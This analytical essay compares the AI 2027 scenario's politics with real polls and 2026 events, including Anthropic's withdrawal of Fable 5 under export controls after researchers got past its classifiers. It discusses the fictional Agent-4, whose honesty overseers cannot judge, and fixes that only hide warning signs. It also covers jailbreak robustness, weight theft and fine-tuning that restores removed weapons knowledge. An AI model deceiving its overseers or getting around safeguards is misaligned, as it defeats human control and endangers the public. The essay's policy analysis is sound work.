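Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, made one of the first objections to the scenario's politics. He argued that Kokotajlo and colleagues had underestimated how unhappy the public would be about AIs that can hack on their own. Replying a few weeks after the scenario's publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues stood by a forecast that only 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027. They expected AI's scariest capabilities to stay secret, and they said the poll is hard to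 move even for problems that worry many people, such as climate change, which had scored 1% the month before.

The reply gives the period only as "in 2027". Taken literally, that includes October, when 20% of Americans in the scenario name AI as the most important problem, which contradicts the reply's 4%. The two figures are consistent if the 4% applies only until the leak. This is the most natural reading, since secrecy was half of the argument for a low figure and the leak ends the secrecy. The scenario also doesn't attribute its 20% to Gallup, although the wording closely matches Gallup's question.

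On that reading, the share would jump by 16 points in about a month. Gallup asks an open-ended question and accepts more than one answer, so a new worry doesn't have to displace an old one. Even so, recent jumps have been smaller. Gallup (2026), which reports telephone interviews with 1,200 adults, shows immigration rising from 10% in January to 20% in February, then falling to 14% in March. War in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 8% in April. A score of 20% would have put AI second in September 2026, behind only poor government and leadership at 30%. A leaked warning that a secret AI is out of control might cause a 16-point jump, but that would be about twice the rise for war in the Middle East.

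So far, the low forecast looks more accurate. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* poll has no separate category for AI, but "advancement of computers/technology" was at 1% in both August and September 2026, or about a dozen people in a sample of 1,200. The environment and climate change also got 1%. Some respondents who worry about AI and work may have answered "unemployment" instead, but that category was also at 1%. The technology category would have to quadruple to reach 4% during 2027.

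Philip's objection was about discontent, though, and there is plenty of that:

- 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll that Bull reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).
- 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies, as the Quinnipiac University Poll found.
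- 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported this Gallup result in September.
- Seven in ten oppose the construction of an AI data centre in their area, and 48% strongly oppose it, in the Gallup survey behind *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026).

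People can hold all these views and still care more about other issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities before the November midterm elections. In January surveys by Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more over the previous year than that of any other issue. In the same surveys, 39% of respondents were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 18% were optimistic. The AI Explained objection and the authors' reply are compatible because many people already dislike AI but very few consider it the country's main problem.

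Another critic, Max Harms, took the opposite view, expecting the public not to take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models. Harms also expected AI companies to be more popular than OpenBrain is in the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that OpenAI's net approval was already −24% in spring 2025 and would probably get worse as people lost their jobs. OpenBrain's net approval in July 2027 is −35%, or 11 points lower. That is a modest fall for two years in which AI goes from a helpful assistant to a cheap replacement for office workers, so the scenario may, if anything, overestimate OpenBrain's popularity.

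The 10,000-person protest in Washington is a poor test of any of this. It would require about one American in 34,000, so its size would depend more on organisers than on national opinion. Seven in ten Americans oppose having a data centre nearby, so there are many potential protesters, but people who object to a building in their own town don't necessarily travel to the capital.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that public anger would be one of several forces that naturally slow AI progress as AI becomes more important. Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that the effect is real but replied that most development in their scenario happens out of public view, before society has felt much of its impact. The July release weakens this reply because it makes a powerful model available to the public. The scenario's speed is a better defence, because only five months separate Agent-3-mini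 from superintelligence, which leaves little time for anger to become policy.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also conceded that their method tends to leave out disruptions. A writer called Yitzi had published an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest together delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. They replied that if each such shock had a 30% chance, a story built by choosing the most likely next step each time would include none of them, even though at least one would probably happen. With three independent shocks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The July chapter therefore lacks serious unrest partly because of this method.

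Outside forecasters now expect less public concern about AI than they did in 2025. In August 2025, the estimate for January 2028 on Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) was 19.3%, almost the same as the scenario's figure for October 2027. By July 2026 it had fallen to 11.7%. A review of 2025 forecasts by the research organisation Epoch AI also found that forecasters had overestimated how prominent AI would become in the public's mind. The lower Metaculus estimate is still more than ten times Gallup's September figure, so Metaculus forecasters expect concern about AI to rise sharply within about a year.

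## Safety tests and the government's response

OpenBrain sells Agent-3-mini despite public hostility and an alarming safety test. A week before the release, the company gives the model to outside evaluators, whose preliminary results suggest that it is extremely dangerous. One evaluator retrains it on publicly available biological weapons data and finds that it then gives amateurs very effective help with such weapons. The government believes that if terrorists obtained the model's weights, it would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. AI 2027 mentions nobody who tries to delay the release.

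### Why the release looks safe

The evaluator's result shows what someone could do with the model's weights, which customers don't get. OpenBrain had removed the biological weapons data before training Agent-3, but anyone who has the weights can undo that with further training. The chapter describes the model as extremely robust to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), so terrorists can't get much use out of it while it stays on OpenBrain's servers.

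The public is therefore safe only while no jailbreak works and nobody steals the weights. Theft is a serious possibility, because Chinese spies stole Agent-2 five months earlier. OpenBrain responded by closing many of its fast internet connections, so that a thief would need more than three months to copy Agent-3, a file of about 10 terabytes. This defence is weaker for a smaller model. If Agent-3-mini's file were a tenth of the size, copying it over the same connections could take little more than nine days. AI 2027 doesn't give the file's size. Distillation normally produces a smaller file, but a model that is ten times cheaper to run isn't necessarily ten times smaller.

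Fine-tuning may be another gap. Agent-1-mini appealed to customers partly because they could easily fine-tune it, meaning train it further for their own purposes. If OpenBrain offers the same service for Agent-3-mini, a customer could attempt what the evaluator did without stealing anything, and OpenBrain would have to screen the training data. The chapter doesn't mention whether OpenBrain offers this service.

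The test also leaves out the story's main danger, an AI with goals of its own. OpenBrain's staff can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or just better at lying, and a week of testing for misuse by humans wouldn't settle that. The July evaluators also don't get access to Agent-3 itself. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment but counted only external releases as deployment, so in May the institute knows nothing about the company's best models.

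### The President, Congress and the Oversight Committee

OpenBrain believes only the executive branch can stop it. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a margin note that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. The White House can also help the company by cutting red tape, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing its competitors. When they ask for regulation in July, the President's support for OpenBrain is enough to defeat them.

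Before then, the government concentrates on secrecy and security. It adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team after Agent-2 is stolen. In May it requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear they might become whistleblowers.

In August the speed of AI research alarms the White House. Officials know that AI is unpopular, so they offer job training and unemployment insurance and point to the booming stock market. They then focus on beating China, tightening controls on chip exports, wiretapping OpenBrain's employees and planning for attacks on Chinese data centres. They also draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over industry, to hand rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from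 20% to 50%. A much smaller group prepares for an AI that escapes human control, and the government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

After the October leak about Agent-4, Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the team responsible for keeping the AI's goals in line with human intentions. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee that includes both government employees and company leaders. The administration considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down after employees protest. Officials were already nervous about OpenBrain's AI and the company's growing power, so the leak speeds up government oversight that might have come anyway.

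### Two votes

The committee must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 internally. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the other.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say the committee votes to slow down because of "immense public pressure" and its own fears about Agent-4. But the backlash happens before the story splits, so the public is just as angry in the ending where the committee continues. In the slowdown ending, AI tops Gallup's poll at 20%, the same share as in the October chapter. Public anger helps create the committee and may tip a close vote, but it doesn't determine the result.

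Public pressure is even less effective after a vote to continue. The extra safety measures OpenBrain announces are quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Voters can demand that a company take safety seriously, but they can't check whether a repair to a secret model has worked. In November most Americans support negotiating with China, which is offering major concessions in exchange for a pause, but the President continues the race. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain instead brings in several dozen outside researchers, who find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

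Secrecy weakens public pressure in two ways. People judge AI mainly by the products they can use, so a large gap between public and private models leaves them worrying about the wrong system. A secret project protected by the government also depends less on public goodwill. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses its models' skill at AI research as a reason not to inform the public, although safety researchers had identified that skill as a danger outsiders needed to know about.

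Slower progress would give the public more influence. If unreliable AI agents made visible mistakes in ordinary workplaces for several years, voters could become alarmed well before anyone built an Agent-4. In the scenario, voters have three months between the release of Agent-3-mini and the leak.

### Is the story too smooth?

Max Harms, who expected AI companies to be more popular, also doubts the scenario's politics. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published but which gives his own views, he calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Its authors have conceded that their method leaves out disruptions. Harms adds that shocks such as wars or sudden legislation can delay AI by more than lucky breakthroughs can speed it up.

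Harms finds the President's deference to advisers too sane and predictable. He also doubts that companies could keep their successes secret, because they need to show off models to attract staff and investors, and because people love to talk about their achievements. If he is right, the government and the public would learn about a model like Agent-4 gradually rather than through a single shocking leak.

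That wouldn't necessarily produce a better response. Harms expects many serious people to dismiss the newspaper story as exaggerated. He finds an Oversight Committee plausible but considers the slowdown ending full of "wildly optimistic miracles". He argues that leaders who are used to managing people would ask for better oversight when they needed a fundamentally different kind of AI. The committee that votes to continue makes roughly this mistake.

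### Mythos, Fable and the export controls

Events in 2026 give some support to the complaint about smoothness, because the American government intervened much earlier than in the story and without waiting for a leak. In April, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software because of the model's hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in policy debate after the announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks.

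On 2 June the President signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, as the Al Habtoor Research Centre notes. According to Just Security, the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress.

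A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for selected partners, but separate AI systems called classifiers monitor its conversations and pass requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model by distillation to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

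Fable 5 stayed on the market for three days. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department used national security export controls against both models on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

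The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its account is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 removed little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

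Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. According to DW, the Commerce Secretary wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

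The episode partly supports the July chapter's reasoning about servers, since Anthropic could withdraw a model from a huge number of users within hours only because it had kept the weights. But it also shows that the chapter makes a large assumption in describing Agent-3-mini as extremely robust to jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance is probably impossible at present for any developer. If Agent-3-mini's safeguards failed in the same way, it would be far more dangerous than Fable 5.

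### An active government, but a narrow one

| Question | AI 2027 | The record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts stronger oversight? | A leaked memo in October 2027 | A company's announcement in April 2026 |
| What danger worries officials? | An AI with its own goals, a company with too much power, job losses | Mainly hacking |
| What happens to the public model? | It stays on sale | Anthropic withdraws it for almost three weeks |
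| What tools does the White House use? | A defence contract and a joint committee | A voluntary framework and export controls |
| What does Congress do? | Issues subpoenas | Drafts bills, none of them yet law |

Officials may not have been worried about safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the shutdown arbitrary and raised the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over the military use of Claude. The treatment of OpenAI is evidence that this was not the only reason. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI came under pressure from the administration and first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted, though it objected to making this the long-term default. The government thus restrained two leading companies within a month, whereas the President in the scenario protects the leading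 company from regulation.

The real White House's methods are closer to those in the scenario. The fictional White House works through a contract and private understandings, and the real one has relied on what Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Such a system can move quickly, but it depends heavily on what the President wants.

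Congress has been about as slow as Kokotajlo and colleagues expected. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bipartisan bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

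The proposals have since become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive, while MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its provisions would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it this month, those provisions would begin around June 2028. That would be too late for the events of the July 2027 chapter, even if they happened in April 2028, as they would at 75% of the predicted speed. The White House can move faster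 than Congress, and its SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

The premise of a passive government therefore looks wrong for public releases, but 2026 is a weaker test of the scenario's main concern, what companies do with unreleased models. The June order and the export controls dealt mainly with outsiders' access. OpenBrain hasn't released Agent-4 when the leak happens in October, so a rule that applied only at release wouldn't have covered it. Such a rule could even encourage a company to withhold its best models, which would widen the gap between what it has and what the public knows about.

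In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to the Senate, citing whistleblower accounts and incidents over the summer involving groups of AI agents. They complained that companies hadn't been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for mandatory independent audits of AI development as well as of finished models. In the scenario, such audits could have found Agent-4 before a whistleblower revealed it.
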